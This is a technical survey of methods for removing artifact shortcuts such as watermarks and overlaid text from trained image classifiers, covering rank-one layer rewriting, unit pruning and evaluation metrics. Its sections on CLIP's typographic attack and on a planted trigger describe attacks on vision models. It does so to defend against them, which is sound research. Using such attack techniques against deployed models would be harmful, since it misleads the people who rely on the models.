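# Editing image classifiers to remove artifact shortcuts: rewriting rules and pruning units

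## Artifact cues and what it means to edit a trained classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "carton" or "goldfish", to a picture. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, whose internal numbers (the weights) are learned from many labelled images. Training strengthens the network's reliance on any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not the pattern belongs to the object. If many photographs of cardboard boxes carry a supplier's watermark, the watermark predicts "carton" well as long as new photographs of boxes carry it too. An artifact cue is a feature, such as a watermark, overlaid text or a trace of how the image was taken, that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the object.

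Someone who finds such a cue can clean the data and retrain the network, or edit the trained network directly. Researchers have edited networks by rewriting what one layer does with the cue, deleting the units that detect it, silencing the components that carry information about written text, and changing weights in the last layer. They have also borrowed methods first built to remove triggers that an attacker planted during training.

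### Watermarks in ImageNet

An early case came from PASCAL VOC, an older image collection in which about a fifth of the horse pictures have a watermark in the lower left corner. According to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that a classifier relied on this watermark and failed once it was gone. They called the effect "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.

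The best-studied cue is in ImageNet, the standard collection of 1,000 classes with roughly 1,300 training images in each. Many of the training images for "carton" have Chinese characters across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, note that the characters name carton factories or people to contact there, so the correlation probably began on the web. None of the carton images in the validation set, used to check a network after training, has these characters. ResNet-50, a widely used network, classifies 48% of those validation images correctly, compared with 76% across all classes.

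To test the link, Li and colleagues laid a transparent watermark over every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The watermark spells the Chinese word for "shortcut" rather than any factory's name, so its presence seems to matter more than its content. Across all the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Larger networks and networks trained on more data generally lost less, but every model lost some accuracy.

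Classes other than "carton" are also affected. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet by placing random seven-character strings on 998 images and measuring how well each class score alone separated the marked copies from the originals. The scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also responded to Chinese characters. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive. A score can shift without changing the predicted label, so this count does not measure how many classes fail.

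A cue can also be much rarer than the carton watermark. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found that 90 of the 1,300 training images for "granny smith", a green apple, carry a watermark. Of these, 53 (about 4% of the class) come from the picture agency iStockphoto. Adding the iStockphoto mark to test images cut ResNet-50's precision for "granny smith", the share of images given that label that were correct, from 90.3% to 53.2%. The precision of a stronger network that had also trained on a far larger private collection fell from 90.3% to 68.3%. Some of the damage was unrelated to apples, because the lines in the mark resemble features of bows, safety pins and reels.

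Direct editing starts with a cue that someone has already found. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) computed heatmaps of the pixels that supported each prediction. They then clustered the heatmaps, and the images that the classifier recognized by their watermark formed a separate group. Boreiko and colleagues altered images until the classifier assigned them to a chosen class. When that class was "granny smith", text-like marks kept appearing in the images.

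### Units, attention heads and ablation

A network passes an image through a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A unit is one neuron or one convolutional filter in a layer. A neuron outputs a single number, while a convolutional filter is a small pattern detector that slides over the image and outputs a map of numbers, one for each location. These outputs are called activations. Bykov and colleagues average a filter's map when they need one number for the whole image. If a unit's activation is high on watermarked images and low on the same images without the watermark, the unit may be a watermark detector.

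Vision transformers divide the image into patches and keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Many also keep an extra vector, the class token, which they use to make the final prediction. An attention head moves information between these vectors. For each vector, it computes a weight for every other vector, then adds in the weighted mixture. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced the effect of written words in one family of models to particular heads in the later half of the network. These heads pass information about text to the class token.

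Ablation, also called pruning, means setting the output of a unit or head to zero. For a unit this amounts to a change in the weights. Let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ in one layer, and let $w_{ji}$ be the weight that connects it to unit $j$ in the next. The input to unit $j$ is

$$z_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i ,$$

where $b_j$ is a constant. A particular unit $k$ enters this sum only through the product $w_{jk}a_k$. Setting $a_k = 0$ removes the product for every $j$. Leaving $a_k$ alone and setting $w_{jk} = 0$ for every $j$ removes it just as completely, so the next layer receives identical input and the network gives identical predictions on every image. The zeros must cover all the unit's outgoing connections, including any that skip over layers. If a normalisation step comes between the two layers, the zero has to be applied after that step.

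Because of this equivalence, one can save the pruned network as an ordinary set of weights and run it without extra code. The equivalence also makes clear that pruning turns the unit off for every image, including those where it was responding to something useful. Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes one in an older ImageNet network that responds to both cars and the heads of cats.

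### CLIP and the typographic attack

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of labels, unlike an ordinary ImageNet classifier. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which produces a vector. According to *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million captioned images from the internet so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. To classify an image, the user writes each candidate label as a short caption and picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector (the smallest angle between the two). This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the candidate classes.

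CLIP's image encoder also responds to written words. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trace this to the training objective, which trains the encoder both to recognise objects and to read text. A typographic attack places a word in the image so that the model predicts the word instead of the object. When Goh and colleagues overlaid "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that a word handwritten on paper often works too.

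The most thorough measurement comes from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), which used photographs of objects next to sticky notes bearing an unrelated handwritten word. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, accuracy fell by 26 points on average. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 97.76% to 36.61%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the note steered this model towards the wrong answer. Results varied widely among chat models that combine an image encoder with a large language model: a mid-sized LLaVA model, which uses a CLIP encoder, lost about 41 points, while GPT-4o lost fewer than three. The weakness still matters in practice because many current vision-language models use CLIP models as their image encoders, as *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free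 Concept Localization* (2026) points out.

The meaning of the characters hardly matters with the carton watermark, but with CLIP the meaning of the word decides the prediction. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on top of three frozen image encoders, using pictures stamped with the name of their own class, and then put the word "husky" on pictures of cats. Accuracy on the cats fell by 42 points with CLIP and by 16 with SigLIP, another encoder trained on captions, but did not fall with DINOv2, which was trained only on images. The sensitivity therefore seems to come largely from learning with captions, which makes it harder to call a plain mistake. A picture that contains the word "iPod" does match the caption "iPod" to some degree, and an edit that stops CLIP from responding to text removes an ability that some users want.

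### Direct edits and the alternative

A direct edit changes a chosen part of a trained network and leaves the other weights unchanged. The usual alternative is to change the data, most simply by deleting the images that contain the cue and retraining from scratch. Anders and colleagues object that this also discards any useful information in those images, which does the most harm when data are scarce, and that the original training may have been too expensive to repeat.

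Correcting a classifier by adding training images can require collecting many new photographs, and these specify the desired behaviour only indirectly. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that associates cows with grass, which would need photographs of cows in many other places. A network trained further on cars with wooden wheels may still not recognise a scooter with wooden wheels.

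More refined retraining methods give extra weight to examples where a cue misleads the classifier. Many of these methods need labels marking which images contain the cue, as *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes. Another option is to edit the training images, for instance by removing a watermark with a generative model. But real data contain several shortcuts, and any set of edited images covers only some of them.

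Direct editing is attractive mainly because it needs little data and only a very restricted change to the weights. Santurkar and colleagues edited CLIP using a single exemplar, a pair of images with and without the written word, and a rank-one update to one layer. However, direct editing requires a stronger assumption about the network, because somebody has to find the part that carries the cue, and that part must not be doing much else. Retraining only the last layer is a borderline case, since it uses data in the ordinary way, but it counts as a direct edit here because every earlier layer stays fixed.

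### Three tests for a repair

A successful repair meets three conditions: the cue loses its effect, everything else stays the same, and the result holds on different data.

To check that the cue has lost its effect, researchers can compare predictions on the same images with and without it. Li and colleagues do this with their watermarked copy of ImageNet. They report how much the watermark changes overall accuracy and how much it raises accuracy on cartons. After a perfect repair, both figures would be zero.

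Checking that an edit has left everything else unchanged usually starts with clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary images without an added artifact. Zaigrajew and colleagues use a related measure, collateral damage, for how removing a concept affects results on images that never contained it. But an average can hide damage to individual classes. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so a network could lose one class entirely and its overall accuracy would drop by only a tenth of a percentage point. This is a real concern for pruning. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes an experiment that silenced the 20 filters most relevant to a watermark in the class "safe", and cautions that other classes may make valid use of the same filters.

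Worst-group accuracy guards against some of this. It is the model's lowest accuracy on any group when the test images are grouped by class and cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), for example, groups faces by whether they are smiling and whether the watermark is faint or strong, which gives four groups. The invented figures below are for a classifier that separates cartons from wooden crates, with the same number of images in each group.

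| Test images | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Carton, no watermark | 80% | 78% |
| Carton, watermark added | 98% | 80% |
| Crate, no watermark | 94% | 92% |
| Crate, watermark added | 30% | 88% |
| **Clean accuracy** | 87% | 85% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | 30% | 78% |

Clean accuracy, the average over the two groups without a watermark, falls by two points. Worst-group accuracy rises by 48 points, and a different group is now the worst. Accuracy on watermarked cartons drops from 98% to 80%, which is mostly the intended effect of the edit, because the extra 18 points over unmarked cartons had come from the watermark. Li and colleagues caution that when data contains more than one cue, the worst group is usually the one where every cue misleads at once, so its accuracy does not show which cue is responsible. Identifying the cue matters because they also found that retraining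 against one shortcut often made networks rely more on another.

The data can differ from those used for the repair in small or large ways. The difference between typed and handwritten words is small. Westerhoff and colleagues digitally added the same words to the same scenes in both forms, and for a typical CLIP-like model the two versions had the same outcome on about 85% of images. On most of the rest, only the typed word fooled the model. Typed text is therefore a reasonable substitute for handwriting and, if anything, a slightly harsher test.

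A cue's correlation with the diagnosis can also reverse between training and test images. Zaigrajew and colleagues use a deliberately skewed set of skin-lesion photographs, some of which include a ruler to show the lesion's size. Rulers appear in 81% of malignant and 31% of benign training images, but in 8% of malignant and 86% of benign test images. A classifier that treats a ruler as a sign of cancer therefore does well on the training images and badly on the test images. Checking a repair only on images that resemble the training set could miss any remaining reliance on the ruler.

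## Rewriting a layer so that the artifact counts as blank

Suppose a developer knows that the word "iPod" on a piece of paper makes CLIP predict an iPod. Santurkar and colleagues argue that the developer should change this bad rule directly instead of collecting more images and hoping that training removes it. Even carefully chosen training data can leave a network with unwanted rules. For example, a network trained on a photograph of a teapot with a note on it, labelled "teapot", might learn to disregard the note, or it might learn to associate the note with teapots. A change to the rule itself should apply to any object with the note on it.

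This approach suits artifacts better than many other faults. As Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, the network already computes a correct internal pattern when the artifact is absent. So the edit only has to make a layer produce the same output for a note with writing on it as for a blank note.

### A layer as a memory of keys and values

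The method comes from Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), who edited image generators in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. A generator produces pictures instead of labelling them, but its layers work much like a classifier's. At each location in the image, a layer receives one vector, the key $k$, and produces another, the value $v$. In the simplest case the layer is a matrix $W$, and $v = Wk$.

A matrix can store pairs of keys and values. If the keys $k_1, k_2, \dots$ all have length one and are at right angles to each other, then

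$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

returns every value exactly, because multiplying by $k_j$ cancels every term except $v_j$. A matrix with $n$ columns has room for only $n$ such pairs. Real networks represent far more patterns than that, so their keys overlap. Bau and colleagues therefore treat the trained weights as a compromise, the $W$ that makes the total squared error $\sum_i \lVert v_i - Wk_i\rVert^2$ as small as possible. This idea goes back to work by Teuvo Kohonen in the 1970s.

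A convolutional layer fits the same description once its weights are reshaped, which doesn't change the computation. For a layer with 512 input channels, 256 output channels and three-by-three filters, each key has 512 numbers. Each value is a three-by-three patch of 256 channels, or 2,304 numbers, so $W$ becomes a matrix of 2,304 rows and 512 columns. In a generator trained on churches, Bau and colleagues found that one key matched similar content at many locations in many images, so changing the value $W$ assigns to one key can change a rule instead of a single picture.

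### The rank-one update

Let $k_*$ be the key for the artifact and $v_*$ the value the layer should produce for it, here the value for a blank surface. The new weights $W'$ must satisfy $W'k_* = v_*$, and they should change the outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible. Writing $\Delta = W' - W$, the total disturbance to the ordinary keys is

$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta k_i \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^{\top}), \qquad C = \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}.$$

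The matrix $C$ holds the second-order statistics of the ordinary keys. Its diagonal shows how heavily ordinary images use each input channel, and its other entries show which channels tend to be active together. Minimising the disturbance while requiring $\Delta k_* = v_* - Wk_*$ is a standard constrained least-squares problem. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$ for some vector $\Lambda$ with one entry per output. If $C$ has an inverse, it follows that

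$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

Every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector, $C^{-1}k_*$, so the update has rank one. The factor $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions that ordinary keys use heavily. Only $\Lambda$ depends on the target value, so the developer can compute $C$ once and reuse it for any later edit to the same layer.

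The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(W' - W)k = \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

$\alpha(k)$ is 1 for the artifact key and 0 for a key that the edit does not change. The edit affects each key in proportion to its overlap with the artifact key, after accounting for $C$.

### A worked example

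Consider a layer with two input channels and one output, with weights $w = (1, 3)$. The text key is $(0, 1)$, which currently gives an output of 3, and the target is 0. There are two ordinary keys, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The second of these uses the same channel as the text, as an ordinary image might if that channel also responded to a fence or a row of windows. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{0-3}{2} = -1.5,$$

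and the new weights are $w' = (1, 3) - 1.5\,(-1, 2) = (2.5, 0)$. A simpler edit ignores $C$ and changes the weights along $k_*$ itself, which gives $(1, 0)$.

| Key | Original output | Edit using $C$ | Edit ignoring $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary: (1, 0) | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Ordinary: (1, 1) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| **Total squared shift, ordinary keys** | | **4.5** | **9** |

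Both edits remove the response to text. Using $C$ halves the total disturbance, from 9 to 4.5, by spreading it across both keys. The output for $(1, 1)$ falls by 1.5 instead of 3, but the output for $(1, 0)$, which has no text component, rises by 1.5. The simpler edit leaves that output unchanged. Using $C$ can therefore change how a network responds to images that don't contain the artifact.

How often each key occurs also matters, because $C$ counts every ordinary key. If $(1, 0)$ occurs a hundred times as often as $(1, 1)$, the update gives weights of about $(1.03, 0)$. The common key then shifts by 0.03, while the rare one shifts by almost 3, nearly as much as if the edit had ignored $C$. The edit therefore does little to protect an uncommon but legitimate pattern that resembles the artifact, and an average over many images would barely show the damage.

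*SALVE* (2025), for example, leaves $C$ out of its rank-one edit to the last layer of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. It uses this edit as a baseline for suppressing a whole class. The edit adds $(v_* - Wk)k^{\top}/\lVert k\rVert^2$ to the weights, which is the simpler edit in the table.

Yang and colleagues argue that the keys in $C$ should include the artifact key, because if it lies outside the space spanned by those keys, the update will damage what the layer has already learned. This does not seem right for a linear layer. Adding $(0, 1)$ to the ordinary keys in the example changes $C$ but gives exactly the same $w'$, since the edit already fixes the output for that key. If the artifact key has a component that no ordinary key shares, an edit along that component does not change the layer's output for any ordinary key. The practical danger is estimating $C$ from too few images,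 which can make a direction look unused when it is not.

### From one matrix to a real layer

In a real network, other steps follow the matrix multiplication, such as normalisation and a function that sets negative numbers to zero, so there is no formula for $\Lambda$. Bau and colleagues keep the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ from the linear case and use gradient descent to adjust $\Lambda$ until the layer's output for the artifact key is close to $v_*$.

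An artifact usually covers several locations, each with its own key. Santurkar and colleagues summarise these keys by their top eigenvector $d$, the single direction that captures most of them, and solve

$$\min_{\Lambda} \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \left\lVert v^*_{ij} - f(k^*_{ij}; W') \right\rVert \quad \text{with} \quad W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}d)^{\top},$$

where $f$ is the whole layer, including its non-linear steps, and $S$ is the set of locations. The exemplar supplies everything else. The keys come from the image with the artifact, just before the layer, and the values come from the image without it, just after the layer. The method never uses a class label.

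Residual networks such as ResNet-50 have skip connections, which add a block's input directly to its output, so information about the artifact can bypass an edited layer. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edit only the last layer in each block and treat the skip connection as part of that layer's output. One edit takes a little over a minute on a single GPU.

### Watermarks in a generator

Bau and colleagues tested the update on watermarks, but in an image generator rather than a classifier. Their model, which generated pictures of churches, had learned to imitate stock-photo watermarks, and 1,000 of its pictures contained 64 visible marks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Setting the 30 units most closely associated with the marks to zero removed all the middle marks but left six at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units still left four and began to alter the buildings. A rank-one update left none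 in either place.

This favours rewriting over pruning, with two reservations. The rewrite depended on pruning, because its target value came from a picture in which pruning had already removed the watermark. The counts also cover only the marks, and for this edit the evidence that the rest of each picture stayed intact is the researchers' own inspection.

They did measure side effects when they turned church domes into spires. They used a rank-ten edit, which allows ten directions of change instead of one. It changed 92% of dome pixels, with a perceptual distance of 0.02 between the old and new pictures outside the domes (0 would mean no visible difference). Editing the same layer without restricting the directions changed 81% of dome pixels and raised the distance to 0.29. Fine-tuning (further training) of every weight in the generator changed 41%, with a distance of 0.36. Restricting the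 change to a few directions therefore seems to prevent much of the side effects, since editing a single layer was not enough.

### Mapping "iPod" to blank

For classifiers, the typographic attack is the clearest test on an artifact cue. Santurkar and colleagues used a smartphone to photograph a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, a roll of toilet tissue, a vase and a wine bottle. They photographed each object alone, with a handwritten "iPod" note attached, and with a blank piece of paper attached. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP consistently misclassified the objects with the "iPod" note but not those with blank paper, so the writing caused the errors.

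They then edited the last layer their method could reach, using a single exemplar. This was either a real photograph of the teapot with its note or an ImageNet picture of a can opener with "iPod" typed over it. They covered the writing with a white patch to make the matching image without the artifact. Each edit corrected every error. The can opener is the better test because the teapot was also one of the six test objects. It also shows that an edit specified with typed letters can carry over to handwriting.

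Six objects is a very small test. A repair that failed on a third of all objects would still succeed on all six about 9% of the time. The objects also all had plain backgrounds and the same word attached.

Santurkar and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on the same exemplar with its correct label, "teapot". Local fine-tuning, which trains only the chosen layer, fixed some of the errors. Global fine-tuning, which also trains every later layer, fixed most of them, but only with particular training settings. It also made the network associate the text "iPod" with "teapot" and markedly lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs of iPods, whereas the edit did not substantially lower clean accuracy. One picture labelled "teapot" is consistent with both "disregard the note" and "this note means teapot", and global fine-tuning produced something closer to the second. The exemplar in an edit rules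 out the second reading because its target is the internal pattern for a blank surface, which contains no class.

### Mapping snow to road

The other realistic test used vehicles on snowy roads, which VGG16, an older convolutional network, often misclassifies. Snow is part of the scene rather than an artifact cue, but the case is useful for judging side effects. The exemplar was an ImageNet photograph of a police van in which the researchers replaced the road with snow texture. The edit mapped the keys for snow to the values for road.

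To test the edit, they collected roughly 130 real photographs from Flickr, covering seven classes, including fire trucks, school buses and motor scooters. Each class had around 20, except traffic lights, which had nine. The edit lowered error rates for several classes, none of which was the police van class used to make it. Neither local nor global fine-tuning improved accuracy on these photographs.

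The edit could harm accuracy on classes such as "ski", where snow is a useful clue. Santurkar and colleagues used an automatic segmentation model to find 246 images containing snow among the 50,000 in the ImageNet test set. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three images, and they conclude that the edit does not disproportionately affect snowy scenes. This result rules out a large overall loss on snowy images, but the 246 images come from many classes, so a serious problem in one class could add only a few errors. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that the edit would be a poor choice if recognising some class depended on snow.

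### The large synthetic study

Since real photographs were scarce, Santurkar and colleagues also generated test cases automatically. A segmentation model found a concept, such as wheels or grass, in existing images, and a style-transfer model gave it a new texture, such as wood, snow or graffiti. They did this for VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scenes. They kept only concepts that affected at least three classes, appeared in at least a fifth of each class's test images and, when altered, lowered accuracy on those images by at least 15%. They also removed cases where the concept was the object itself, because a classifier can't be expected to tell a poodle from a terrier when the whole dog has a new texture.

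Each edit used exemplars from one class, the target class. The remaining altered images, from that class and others, went into a validation set (30%) and a test set (70%). The score was

$$\text{errors corrected} = \frac{N_{\text{pre}}(D) - N_{\text{post}}(D)}{N_{\text{pre}}(D)},$$

where $D$ contains the images that the network classified correctly before the change of texture, and $N_{\text{pre}}$ and $N_{\text{post}}$ count its errors on the altered versions before and after the edit. If wooden wheels cause 200 errors and 150 remain after the edit, the score is 25%. A negative score means that the edit caused more errors than it fixed.

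An edit can always correct more errors if more damage elsewhere is acceptable, so the researchers allowed overall test accuracy to fall by at most 0.25%. If no setting met this limit, they left the network unedited. The exact limit made little difference to the results. The limit is strict for average accuracy, but two ImageNet classes could still fail completely without exceeding it.

Within that limit, rewriting with only three exemplars often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. It also worked on textures held out from the edit, such as a different kind of wood. This is the best evidence that rewriting changes a rule and not just the answers for one class, although a 20-point reduction can leave most errors uncorrected. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the target class, including on held-out textures, but in other classes it typically caused more errors than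 it fixed. More exemplars or a looser accuracy limit often made this worse.

Fine-tuning trains towards a label instead of an internal pattern, and it can also move the weights in any direction, so comparing it with rewriting doesn't show which difference matters. To separate the two, Santurkar and colleagues ran their own method without the rank-one restriction. It corrected far fewer errors, both in the target class and in others, probably because the extra freedom let the weights overfit the few exemplars. The exact direction may matter less than the low rank. *Edit at your own risk* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of rewriting's success simply to low-rank updates. It also finds that edits nearly always make a network less robust to shifted data.

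Edits to later layers worked better than edits to earlier ones. Matching the keys and values across the whole image also worked better than matching them only where the concept appeared, perhaps because including the rest of the image helps keep other outputs from changing.

None of these synthetic cases involved a watermark or an overlaid word. They support rewriting as a general technique, but this study's only direct evidence that it removes an artifact cue from a classifier is the six photographs.

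### From one word to text in general

Santurkar and colleagues tested only the word "iPod", so their results don't show how the edit affects other words. For a linear layer, the formula for side effects shows that the edit changes every key's output by some multiple of the same vector, the value for "blank" minus the value for "iPod". If the key for "pizza" overlaps with the key for "iPod" because both are writing, the edit will subtract part of the output for "iPod" from the output for "pizza" but leave whatever is specific to "pizza". A note that reads "pizza" would therefore probably still mislead the network. Non-linear steps complicate this, but they give no particular reason to expect that editing one word would work for all the others.

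The carton watermark may be a better candidate for a single edit. The presence of Chinese characters seems to matter more than what they spell, so different watermarks may share most of their effect on the output. Santurkar and colleagues did not try this edit.

To cover more words, one could use exemplars with several of them and allow the update several directions, as Bau and colleagues did with the domes. But each extra direction gives the edit another way to disturb ordinary keys, and dropping the rank restriction entirely made rewriting worse in the synthetic study. *Dyslexify* instead addresses text as a whole by silencing the attention heads that carry written information. A narrow rewrite can still be an advantage, because it leaves CLIP able to read other words.

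### Choosing which layer to edit

Yang and colleagues apply rank-one editing to unwanted cues and choose the layer separately for each case. They gradually blend the image with the artifact into the clean one and track how each layer's features contribute to the change in the prediction. These contributions add up to the same total in every layer, so the layers can be compared. They then weight the contributions by the direction $C^{-1}k_*$, because a rank-one update can act only along that direction. They edit the layer with the largest result and repeat the procedure until the predictions for the two images are close enough or the network has lost a set amount of accuracy.

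In one experiment, they pasted a logo onto 60% of the training images in one ImageNet class, then trained a ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The gap, in percentage points, is the difference in accuracy between images of that class with and without the logo.

| Repair | Exemplars | All classes | Without logo | With logo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.0 | 81.3 | 91.7 | 10.4 |
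| Fine-tuning one layer | 20 | 68.2 | 64.6 | 75.0 | 10.4 |
| Rewriting the last layer | 1 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 87.5 | 6.3 |
| Rewriting chosen layers | 1 | 67.5 | 81.7 | 85.8 | 4.2 |
| Rewriting chosen layers | 20 | 68.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 2.1 |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the class without reducing its dependence on the logo. Rewriting reduced the dependence and left accuracy on clean images of the class intact. Choosing the layer worked better than always editing the last one (6.3 against 4.2 points), but the class has only about 50 test images, so the difference amounts to a single image. Using a single exemplar did more harm here than in the work on "iPod". It lowered accuracy across all classes by about 1.5 points, and Yang and colleagues had set a limit of 7%, far looser than 0.25%. With 20 exemplars, the overall loss was only 0.1 points.

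The researchers also tested the edit on a cue that nobody had planted. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, some benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and the classifier had learned to use it. The researchers made ten exemplars by covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the same photograph. Before the edit, accuracy was 26 points higher on images with patches than on images without them. The edit reduced the gap to 1.5 points, and overall accuracy rose from 79% to 80%. The gap narrowed because accuracy on the patched images fell from 87.5% to 62.5%, while accuracy on the others barely changed. The edit removed correct answers that had depended on the patch, but it did not make the classifier better at recognising the lesions themselves.

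The artifact's position seems to matter little. Yang and colleagues planted a trigger in several parts of the training images, then repaired the network with one exemplar showing the trigger at the bottom right. The trigger's success rate there dropped from 99.7% to 6.4%, and at three other positions it ended between 9% and 9.5%. This is roughly what we would expect if a key describes the content of a location rather than its position.

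### Rewriting vision transformers

Santurkar and colleagues worked with convolutional networks, and their results may not carry over to vision transformers, where attention heads mix information from different parts of the image. The feed-forward layers, which process each vector separately between attention steps, are the natural place to look for keys and values. ROME, a method for changing facts in language models, makes a similar rank-one update to these layers.

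*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared editing methods, including a version of ROME. Each method received one misclassified image and its correct label. The researchers then tested whether the correction extended to images with the same kind of error, such as other volleyballs mistaken for basketballs, and whether it left unrelated predictions alone. For the second test, they chose 2,071 images the classifier was already unsure about, because most ImageNet validation images are too easy to reveal damage. Nearly every method corrected the image it was given, but few did well on both tests. The researchers concluded that the ROME edit showed "limited promise in generalizing to ViTs".

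That is evidence against using the language-model version unchanged, but it does not show whether rewriting can remove an artifact from a vision transformer. The benchmark contains unusual photographs, oil paintings and scenes under stage lighting. It includes correct labels but no matching images without the cue, so the method lacks the clean internal pattern that makes artifacts well suited to rewriting.

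The researchers' own method does not use the rank-one formula. A second network, called a hypernetwork, takes the misclassified image as input and selects a small share of the weights in feed-forward layers eight to ten. Ordinary gradient descent then adjusts only those weights. To train the hypernetwork, the researchers pasted a patch from one image onto another and rewarded choices of weights that let the classifier recover its original prediction. The method gave the best balance between correcting similar errors and preserving other predictions. It might work well on artifacts, since an irrelevant pasted patch resembles a watermark, but the researchers did not test it on any.

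They also object that Santurkar and colleagues' method requires the user to know the concept, its location in the image and what it should become. These requirements are modest for an artifact already found, because the concept is known and the target is a blank surface. The location matters when making the exemplar, but the update itself worked better without it. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier methods because they often need object masks and change representations one image at a time. It proposes editing a whole class at once by adding, subtracting or scaling vectors that represent how training adapted the model to each class.

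By late 2026, general-purpose language models could make such edits. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) tested five of them on editing ResNets and vision transformers without gradients. The tasks were moving a concept to another class and correcting errors, not removing artifacts. Although the models could change any weight, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 almost always edited the final layer, and Opus's changes there were close to rank one. Opus built them from the contrast between images whose predictions should change and images whose predictions should not, which protects other behaviour more crudely than $C$ does.

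The results on vision transformers depended on the task. Ropinski and Kranz subtract the share of unwanted changes from the share of successful ones, so a perfect edit scores 1. Astra scored 0.77 and Opus 0.81 when moving a fine-grained category into another of 20 broader classes, but only 0.50 and 0.33 when moving a bird species between two classes. Training the transformer in advance on simulated edits raised the bird scores to 0.74 and 0.76. Across all networks and training methods, however, accuracy on the full test sets ended 3 to 4 points below the unedited network's, a much larger loss than Santurkar and colleagues allowed.

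An agent may not be needed when someone has already identified the cue. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) had Opus repair vision models broken during installation, such as by a wrong channel order. On segmentation and detection models, it repaired 33 of 48 faults, while a fixed script written afterwards with knowledge of the fault types repaired 30. On five fault types that no script covered, the agent repaired 15 of 15 faults and the script repaired four. The agent's advantage was in diagnosing the fault, which Santurkar and colleagues assume the developer has already done.

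## Pruning the neurons and filters that respond to the artifact

Deleting units is simpler than rewriting a layer. If particular units detect the text or the watermark, setting them to zero keeps that information from reaching later layers. The developer doesn't have to supply an output for the layer to produce in place of the artifact, and needs no matrix $C$ or training. The edit is just a list of units, so anyone can check or reverse it.

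Zeroing a few dozen units removed most of the watermarks from the church generator's pictures, which gives some reason to expect pruning to work on a classifier. A classifier is harder to fix because it produces no pictures in which the artifact would be visible. The developer has to find the units that detect the artifact among thousands of others, then check whether the predictions still depend on it.

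### Describing every unit in words

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a tool that automates the search by writing a short description of each unit. MILAN takes the 15 images that activate a unit most and marks the regions where the unit is most active. A captioning model then proposes phrases for what those regions have in common. To train this model, the researchers paid crowd workers for 60,000 descriptions of about 20,000 units from seven networks.

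The most probable phrase is often too general, since something like "parts of objects" fits almost any unit. For a set of regions $E$, MILAN therefore looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2 .$$

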